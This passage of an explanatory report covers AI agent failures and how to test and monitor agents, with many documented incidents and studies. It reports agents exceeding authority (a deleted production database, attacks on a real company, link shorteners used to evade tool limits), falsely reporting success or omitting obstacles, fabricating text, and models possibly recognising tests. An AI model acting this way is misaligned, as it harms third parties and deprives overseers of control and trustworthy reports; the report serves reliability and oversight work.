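| Action beyond authority | Split a large payment in two to stay under its approval limit | What enforces the limit, apart from the agent's instructions? |
| False report of success | Mark an invoice as paid after the bank has rejected the transfer | Who compares the report with the bank's record? |
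| Error turned into plausible text | Receive an error page from the bank and tell the finance team about "normal settlement delays" | Can error messages get into the material the agent writes from? |
| Endless repetition | Retry a transfer all night because no confirmation arrives, although every attempt goes through | What limits the number of payments, as well as the number of steps? |

A single incident can belong under several headings, and most of the documented ones do.

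### Wrong actions

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false statement about a murder. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description.

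Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). A filter that blocked only the prohibited actions would have let the tip through.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police website's notification email went to spam and that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The detection latency was 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, which their records showed was marked as spam and never forwarded,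 according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept detectives from pursuing a false lead, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to ask who had sent it.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

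### Right actions on the wrong object

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from hacking exercises, in which a model is supposed to break into a simulated company. In one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude directed its assigned attack at the real company instead.

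Names are poor identifiers in offices too. If a company has two suppliers called Northgate Services, an agent that looks up suppliers by name can pay the wrong one even if it does everything else correctly.

Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent, discussed earlier, describes a real error similar to the payments agent's slipped row. A program read a model's output by position, treating each line in a group as a particular field. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator where the title should have been. Those users could see that something was wrong, whereas a shifted bank account number looks like any other account number.

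A test action can also reach a live system. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice environments failed to load. Filling in the forms would have been harmless in the practice environment. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, so the number of applications and the identity of the agency rest on Cross's account.

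### Actions beyond authority

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from ordinary-language requests, deleted the live production database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. He publicly reported at the time that the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

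The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the database, so nothing stopped the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That separation works even if an agent ignores its instructions.

Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), described in August a smaller case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which helped its user get a place, and it could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved either action. ASD called this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

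The most serious of these cases is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models went outside the hacking test they had been told to solve. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents above.

### False reports of success

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that was still recoverable. Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier filled a database with thousands of invented people and given false accounts of test results.

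The agent wrote that it had panicked. The model generated that explanation afterwards. The command log is much better evidence of what happened, and decisions about repair should rest on it too.

A simple script can produce false success without a language model. In the system Wu studied, a weekly review depended on a call to a model. When the call failed, a script collected leftover headings and sent them out as the review, and the status file recorded that the model had run. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

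The same system had automatic checks on its own rules, but 67 of them ran an empty instruction for months. The checking program looked for their code in the wrong field, found none and recorded a pass each time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the new check for it did not fail. This method is a form of controlled fault testing.

### Errors turned into plausible text

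Wu coined the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into coherent, fitting and false output. The clearest example began with one malformed character:

1. A nightly job asked a language model to summarise about 290 notes. The malformed character cut off one of the requests, and the model service returned an error.
2. The job's logging code wrote the error message to the same output channel as the summaries, and the program saved it as if it were a summary.
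3. A second call asked a model to find themes across the saved material. It received error messages from a technical platform and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
4. The system sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis, and the episode was unrelated to the real break-in at Hugging Face. No test failed and no alarm sounded. An ordinary program would probably have shown the error or an empty page, and a reader could have seen from either that something was wrong.

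In another incident, the system stored one of its own alerts in the user's chat history. The user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. The user could have followed them, so an agent's false text can lead to a wrong action even when the agent has no tools to take that action itself.

Wu treats these incidents as failures of the surrounding system, because the model handled its input as models normally do. The most effective fix for the invented crisis was a one-line change that sent error messages to a separate channel. Wu also added instructions against fabrication, but ranks them as the last layer of defence. After a set of such measures, the targeted patterns fell by between 53% and 92% in the affected job. Those patterns included long causal chains and claims that one thing must follow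 from another, so the drop shows that the writing became more cautious but does not directly measure whether the reports were true.

### Endless repetition

Agents normally work in a loop, where the model receives the result of each step before choosing the next. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as one that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

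Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code calls a model, and if the model's output contains a web search request, the code adds the request and the tool's reply to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the output contains no tool request, because nothing in that part of the code limits the number of calls or the time they take.

Each call in such a loop costs more than the last, because it sends the whole conversation again. If every round adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), 10 calls process 55,000 tokens in total and 100 calls process about five million. The 100 calls therefore cost roughly 90 times as much as the 10, ignoring discounts for repeated text.

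Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches source code for loops of this kind and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It gave 74 warnings, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched. The warnings are usually right, but these results don't show how many loops the tool missed. The 68 confirmed warnings identify code that *could* repeat endlessly, not observed cases of agents doing so.

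Popular agent frameworks let developers set a maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers may omit the limit, set it badly, or apply it to a part of the program other than the one that repeats. Even a limit in the right place may be too high for the action involved. With a limit of 50 turns, the payments agent could send the same transfer dozens of times.

Heartbeats and watchdog timers are little help here. An agent in an endless loop is running and may look unusually busy.

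### Wu's 22 silent failures

Wu's study follows one system closely enough to show how errors stayed hidden. It covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. To qualify, an incident had to reach the live system, go through a period in which every automated indicator looked healthy, and end with a full written investigation.

The six-part list above sorts failures by what the agent did. Wu's five classes sort them by how the error escaped notice.

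| Wu's class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A standard tool on the live machine rejected an invalid character, which killed a monitoring script for seven days |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | An exhausted free quota reached the owner as an uninformative "Bad Gateway" message |
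| Fabrication | 4 | The invented platform crisis |
| Omitted steps and blind instruments | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The range is approximate, since the study also describes a nine-hour outage and the empty checks that passed for months. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes under a filename that the software reserved for controlling heartbeats. The notes switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with only an acknowledgement, which another component removed before it reached the user. The user got no replies even though every component worked as designed.

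In the 60-day case, a backup had stopped working because the operating system was denying it access to an external disc. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access, so they returned empty results, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. In the nine-hour outage, the messaging service was down and three separate alarms failed to alert anyone.

These were stops that nobody noticed, and so was the job that never ran. Citing the study as 22 cases of an agent acting wrongly is therefore a misreading.

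People caught roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output. Others emerged when code ran on the live machine or when the system's checks tested one another, but Wu gives no percentages for those. Unit tests caught almost none. Wu acknowledges that this is partly a selection effect, since a problem that a test caught in time never became a silent incident.

Wu also examined 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place beforehand could have caught them. The checks would not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though there was a partial warning in two cases. In 12, the root cause was in an area that no check had ever addressed. Wu judged that checks added afterwards would at least half block a recurrence of 13 incidents (87%).

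The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the unit tests, an incident that the checks had prevented could not have entered the sample. The 87% is a judgement about new checks by the people who wrote them. Still, the contrast is believable, because it is much easier to write a check for a failure that has already happened. Anthropic's response to its own incidents has the same limit. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. That is a good sign for those cases but weak evidence that the tooling would block other kinds of failure.

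The study covers one personal assistant on one Mac, run by its owner. Wu and Claude, which helped to build and operate the system, classified the incidents without independent coders. Claude also co-wrote the investigations and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Wu discloses all of this and has published the investigations, which lets outsiders check the counts, though the judgements about causes are harder to check. The mechanisms are more useful than the percentages, which should not be applied to other systems, and Wu does not claim otherwise.

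### Mistakes, bad input and unauthorised means

Incidents that look alike can need different checks, depending on why the agent acted as it did. It may have made a mistake despite having good information, acted sensibly on bad information, or pursued its goal by means that nobody authorised.

The Philadelphia tip was a mistake. The page in front of Claude contained no description of a suspect, so comparing the two would have shown that the description was invented. A more capable model might also make fewer errors of this kind.

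The payments agent had bad information, so a better model would have made the same payments. The information needed checking against an unaffected source. The same check works against attackers who supply bad information deliberately, for example by emailing a false change of bank details.

An agent that uses unauthorised means may produce exactly the result its owner wanted. The gym assistant's user wanted to book classes, and a check of the bookings alone would have passed. Catching this behaviour requires a limit enforced outside the agent or a record of how it got the result. Most of the cases in Anthropic's October report are of this kind. Anthropic calls the pattern "persistence". When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as Fortune quotes the report. This is a problem for continuity plans because an obstacle that would halt a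 conventional program can trigger the wrong action in an agent.

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July had different causes, though they sounded much the same in the news. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This false information played a large part in Anthropic's incidents. Correct instructions might have prevented some of them, but probably would not have been enough to prevent OpenAI's.

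The Replit agent's deletion of a database is hard to classify. The agent exceeded its authority, but the deletion achieved nothing for anybody, so it looks more like a mistake than a shortcut. Restricting the agent's access would have prevented it in either case, so a reviewer can recommend that without settling what the agent was "trying" to do.

### What incident collections leave out

These cases don't show how often agents fail while running compared with how often they stop. Wu left out obvious crashes because the operators handled them as routine work and didn't write investigations. News reports have a similar bias because an agent that hits an error and stops isn't newsworthy.

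Published incident rates depend heavily on what is counted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. The first figure comes from a single exercise with safeguards turned off, and the second counts only the break-ins that the search found. Neither is an estimate for an agent that pays invoices. Anthropic's October report gives no rate, and Rijo points out that it doesn't state how many incidents there were or how many transcripts were reviewed.

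Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. This search was far larger than most companies could afford, and it still relied on a model to recognise the problem.

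Public databases have the same gaps. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in an international incident monitor, lists three affected organisations and dates the events from April to July. Anthropic disclosed the January incident eight days after the entry's date. Such databases are useful for finding kinds of failure to add to a list like the one above, but they are a poor basis for deciding which kind is most common.

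An organisation can get better figures on its own agent by counting every task. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks in a month and 400 stop with an error. Staff check a random 500 of the 9,600 it reports as complete and find five wrong. The best estimate is that 96 of the 9,600 are wrong, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 30 to 220. If customers complained about two of them, a register based on complaints would list two wrong results and no stops, even though stops were more common. Wu recommends that every report of an agent incident also record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it.

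## Testing whether an agent stops when it should

The agent in the last example stopped on 400 tasks and got an estimated 96 wrong, so about 19% of its failures were wrong results. A trial can provide this figure before the agent does any real work. Staff give the agent tasks whose right outcome they know, including some that it cannot properly complete. They record whether each run ended in the right action, a reported stop, an unreported stop or a wrong action.

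The two kinds of task need separate counts. Suppose the company tests the payments agent on 900 sound invoices and on 100 from suppliers with no account number on file. It pays 880 of the sound ones correctly, stops on 15 and pays five wrongly, so a quarter of its failures on sound invoices are wrong actions. Of the 100 invoices it can't properly pay, it stops on 70 and invents or borrows an account number for 30. The overall error rate of 3.5% hides this 30% error rate, which is the better guide to what the agent will do when something goes wrong.

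### Guessing and declining

The simplest test of this kind asks a model factual questions and counts how often it declines when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 open-answer questions. Its "hallucination rate" is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The calculation excludes correct answers. The rate below for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

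| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions it did not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 590 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 500 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 110 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 40 |

The rate does not measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would get the best possible rate, 0%, and in one ranking by Artificial Analysis a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model with a lower rate can also give more wrong answers. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives 236 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, while one that answers 30% correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 350.

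Artificial Analysis interprets the rate as a tendency to guess, which is only roughly right. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, and some wrong answers occur because the model learned something false. The payments agent's errors also came from false information, not from guessing.

Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) also recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed, revised and added test questions in October, so the later figure of 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

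### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace wrong answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

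Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. This gives developers who want a high score a reason to train models that always guess.

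They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure should decline to answer, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it would score 0.6 points on average.

Some scoring has moved in this direction. In Artificial Analysis's main index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Under those weights, a model that knows 60% of the answers and declines to answer the rest would raise its score by guessing only if the guess had more than about a 56% chance of being right.

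In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that users would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer, say, 30% of their questions. Estimating confidence properly also takes extra computation. Xing accepted that the remedy makes economic sense where errors are expensive, as in finance or medicine, so the objection is weaker for an agent that pays invoices. A harder problem is that penalties help only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and the evidence on that is mixed.

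### Measuring whole tasks

An agent's task has many steps, and a final success rate doesn't show how most of them went. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics and sorts them into four groups borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
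| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats or tool interfaces change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity when the agent does break one |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two benchmarks. They ran each task five times to measure consistency. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's predictability score, because a sound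 agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A company that tests an agent should therefore check its own answer key before attributing failures to the agent.

A task's outcome consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

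Suppose agent A tries three invoices five times each and succeeds five times on the first, four on the second and never on the third. It has succeeded in nine of 15 runs, and its consistency is (1 + 0.36 + 1) / 3, or 0.79. Agent B succeeds three times on each invoice, so it also has nine successes, but its consistency is 0.04. Staff can identify the kind of invoice that agent A always fails on and stop giving it that kind, but they can't do this with agent B, which might fail on any invoice.

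A stop and a payment to a stranger both count as failures, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. With the slipped row in its database, the payments agent would have scored a perfect 1.

### How the agents did

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

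Studies use two different measures of whether agents know when they have failed. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success, so an agent that says it is 80% sure should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that claimed 80% confidence for every invoice and paid 80% correctly would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which invoices to hold back.

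Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A rule such as "stop and ask when unsure" depends on discrimination, so a company should measure it on its own tasks before relying on the rule. The company should also ask for the agent's confidence before the payment goes out. Rabanser and colleagues asked after each task was complete, which works for research but is too late to prevent a transfer.

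Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for all the models, which is a concern for anyone planning to give an agent access to a payment system.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with one high-severity violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. A reviewer should ask for the list of violations as well as the score.

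The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest, and the study used only one agent program for each benchmark. A language model judged the violations and could have made mistakes.

### Breaking a service on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a tool or service to see whether the agent halts, retries or carries on without it. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, including failed logins and failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy.

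A metric that divides an agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them gives full credit to an agent that reaches the right result by skipping a broken safety check, and marks down one that stops because the check is unavailable.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. They wrote 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries, each with a protective step that the agent had to complete first, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. Seven models did the tasks with all services working, with faults in random places, and with faults aimed at the protective service. They judged the results from the files, uploads and queries and ignored the agents' own reports.

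| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Runs that acted without the protection | Runs that dropped it after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | None possible |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Of the 50 runs that dropped the protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task. Someone who checked only whether the report was uploaded would have passed those 39.

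In a third of the runs with no fault (first row), the agent acted without the required protection. A company that tested only with broken services would blame the faults for failures that happen anyway, so it also needs a comparison run with everything working.

Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,296 runs across four of the models, in which they varied how the broken service described its state. Clearer error messages made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs when the message plainly reported a failure, 31% when it said the step was incomplete and 34% when it said the status was unknown. In 68 runs, an agent went ahead even though a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

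The models behaved very differently. When the protective service failed in the first experiment, DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs, whereas GPT-4.1 mini ignored the protection from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the models are old or small, and none is among the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The method is still useful. For the payments agent, staff could switch off the service that checks for duplicate invoices and see whether the agent holds payments until the service returns.

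Testers should run fault-injection tests where the agent cannot reach a real bank. Some of Anthropic's agents sent real visa applications after their practice environments failed to load, and fault-injection tests deliberately cause that kind of failure.

### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

An agent can respond sensibly to an obstacle and then leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes this problem in the company's November 2026 models. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A company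 that uses the same models in a different agent program can't assume it will get the same benefit.

Artificial Analysis found a possibly related weakness in GPT-6.2 Sol. The model scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it omitted key facts more often.

A trial should grade what the agent reports separately from the work it does. Suppose staff remove one of 12 monthly bank statements from a folder and ask the agent for the year's total. An agent that adds up the other 11 months and mentions the gap has done well. If it gives the same total without mentioning the gap, it has failed silently, even though its arithmetic is correct.

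Impossible tasks are also worth including because they show whether the agent will exceed its authority to finish. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted scope in 48% of cases on a test of hard or impossible tasks. OpenAI ran that test without its product safeguards, so the figure describes the model's tendency more than what a customer would likely experience.

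### What the tests miss

Testing for rare failures requires very large trials. If the payments agent handles 300 test invoices with no wrong payments, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 50,000 invoices a year, that would be 500 wrong payments. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test invoices with no errors. The test invoices would also have to resemble the real ones, including unusual kinds that arrive only twice a year.

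Neither Rabanser's tests nor Ma's would have caught the slipped row, because neither gave the agents data that looked valid but was wrong. Ma and colleagues made services fail or return an uncertain result. Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of data, such as the order of fields, but not its meaning. To test for this kind of error, staff would have to shift the bank details in a copy of the database and count the payments that go out before anything stops them. The agent probably won't stop on its own, so the exercise mainly tests the checks around it.

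The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that decisions about deploying agents also depend on which tasks are sampled, how hard they are and which judge grades them. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave on different work, and the company needs to repeat the trial whenever the model, its tools or its data change.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study doesn't show that models act differently once they recognise a test, but a high stopping rate in an obviously artificial trial deserves some suspicion. Copies of real past invoices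 therefore make better test material than invented ones from "Test Supplier Ltd". After launch, the company can compare how often the agent stops on flawed invoices with the rate in the trial. It still needs to check live actions and rehearse its own response.

### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that stopped at every doubt would make few wrong payments but would be of little use. Suppose a stopped invoice costs £10 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment costs £1,000 on average. The agent should then pay only if it is more than 99% likely to be right, because a 1% chance of losing £1,000 has an expected cost of £10, the same as stopping. With a 99% threshold, the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose deducts 99 points for each error.

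The same costs can be used to choose between two agents. For every 1,000 invoices, a cautious agent stops on 80 and gets two wrong, while a bold one stops on 10 and gets 12 wrong. The cautious agent costs £2,800 and the bold one £12,100. If a wrong payment cost only £50, because most recipients sent the money back, the bold agent would be cheaper, at £700 against £900. The two agents cost the same when a wrong payment costs £70. A company therefore needs a rough estimate of what a wrong action costs before it can soundly decide how often its agent should stop.

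The £10 figure holds only while the clerks can keep up. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a day and its clerks can clear 50 stopped ones, the cautious agent adds 30 to the backlog every day. Suppliers then wait longer, and managers come under pressure to relax the rules that make the agent stop.

An agent that is made to stop can still complete more of its tasks if it has a permitted way to continue. Ma and colleagues ran a third experiment in which software outside the agent blocked any action that lacked its required protection. With the protective services failing, GPT-4o mini completed only 26% of its tasks when the software just blocked actions. Completion rose to 64% when the software also listed the missing protections and another way to obtain them. DeepSeek Flash rose from 78% to 100%, while Qwen Plus gained less. No run with blocking lost a protection, with or without this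 help.

How much stopping is acceptable also depends on who sees the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If the payments agent only drafted transfers for a clerk to approve, it could be allowed to guess more often, as long as the clerk checked each account number against the invoice.

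## Checking actions against rules, records and outcomes

Software can do part of the clerk's checking by comparing an agent's actions with rules, with records kept by other systems and with the final outcome. None of these comparisons requires knowing why the agent acted. Checks can prevent harm if they run before an action. Later checks can draw on more information, but they can only limit the harm.

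Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order and tells the shop's payment provider to send money back. It makes about 180 refunds a day, averaging £45 each, or roughly £8,000 a day.

### Before the refund

The simplest check is a permission list. The refund agent can look up orders, refund a card and write to customers, but the shop's software rejects any attempt to send a bank transfer or change a price. The next simplest is a limit on value and rate, such as £200 for one refund and five refunds a minute. The market access rule requires brokers to have similar controls.

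Preconditions are facts that must be true before an action goes ahead. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lists those for the retail agent in τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests. The customer must own the order and must have proved their identity and confirmed the change. The agent must have read the order's status. For a return, the order must also have arrived. The whole policy takes 17 rules for 16 tools.

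A precondition such as "the customer has confirmed" does nothing if the agent can satisfy it simply by asserting it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. A language model drafts the rules from a written policy, and ordinary code checks the drafts. The finished gate then decides on each call in microseconds without using a model.

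In τ²-bench trials, the gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline agent, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retail agent. The airline agent's starting figure is based on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and falls to 36.8% on a looser one. Task success stayed the same or improved.

The checking code repaired or rejected 37% of the airline draft rules and 13% of the retail ones. One draft required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. That blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. Another rule looked sound but refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had succeeded. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. A company can test a rule the same way on last month's correct refunds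 before switching it on.

An agent can complete its task after a monitor blocks one of its calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports on a monitor that blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The agent still completed the task in 76% of the airline trials with a blocked call and 82% of the retail ones. The monitor blocked 24 of the retail calls because of where the refund would go.

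The number of blocked actions is poor evidence that a gate works, although suppliers may quote it as such, because a gate that refuses legitimate refunds also produces a high count. *POLAR* (2026) logged 1,745 blocked decisions and acknowledges that the log cannot show how many were mistaken or how much harm the blocks prevented. Someone has to review a sample of the refusals to find out.

### During the run

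An invariant is a condition that must always hold. One invariant for the shop is that total refunds on an order never exceed the price the customer paid. Checking it catches a second full refund even if each refund looks normal by itself.

The check and the payment have to happen as one step. Suppose two copies of the agent handle two emails about the same £60 order. Each checks the record, finds no earlier refund, and sends £60. Both checks were correct when they ran, but one was out of date by the time its refund was sent, as with the delayed DNS program's check in the AWS outage. The payment software should reserve the £60 for the first request before it considers the second.

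A budget limits what the agent can use in total. The shop might allow 30 tool calls and one refund per conversation, and £10,000 of refunds a day across all copies of the agent. Budgets are a good defence against endless repetition because they work whatever its cause, but a weak one against a handful of wrong refunds, which fit easily within the daily limit.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

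In what aircraft and vehicle engineers call run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor checks a controller that is too complex to verify. The complex controller runs the vehicle until the vehicle is about to leave a region known to be safe. The monitor then switches control to a less capable backup that is simple enough to analyse thoroughly. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller.

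The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground, in which the pilot acts as the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

The monitor has to act in time, as TR 5469 requires for moving systems. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its monitor measures the distance ahead ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between measurements, so braking must start with at least 42 metres left. A wider margin would allow for worse brakes or a wet road, but the car would also brake unnecessarily more often.

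When an AI agent handles refunds, a single call sends the shop's money without any earlier warning, so a monitor has to check every call before it goes out. If the monitor blocks a call, the case can go to a clerk's queue or to a small program that refunds only simple cases. The clerk or program should rely on the original order and the customer's message, not on the agent's summary of the case.

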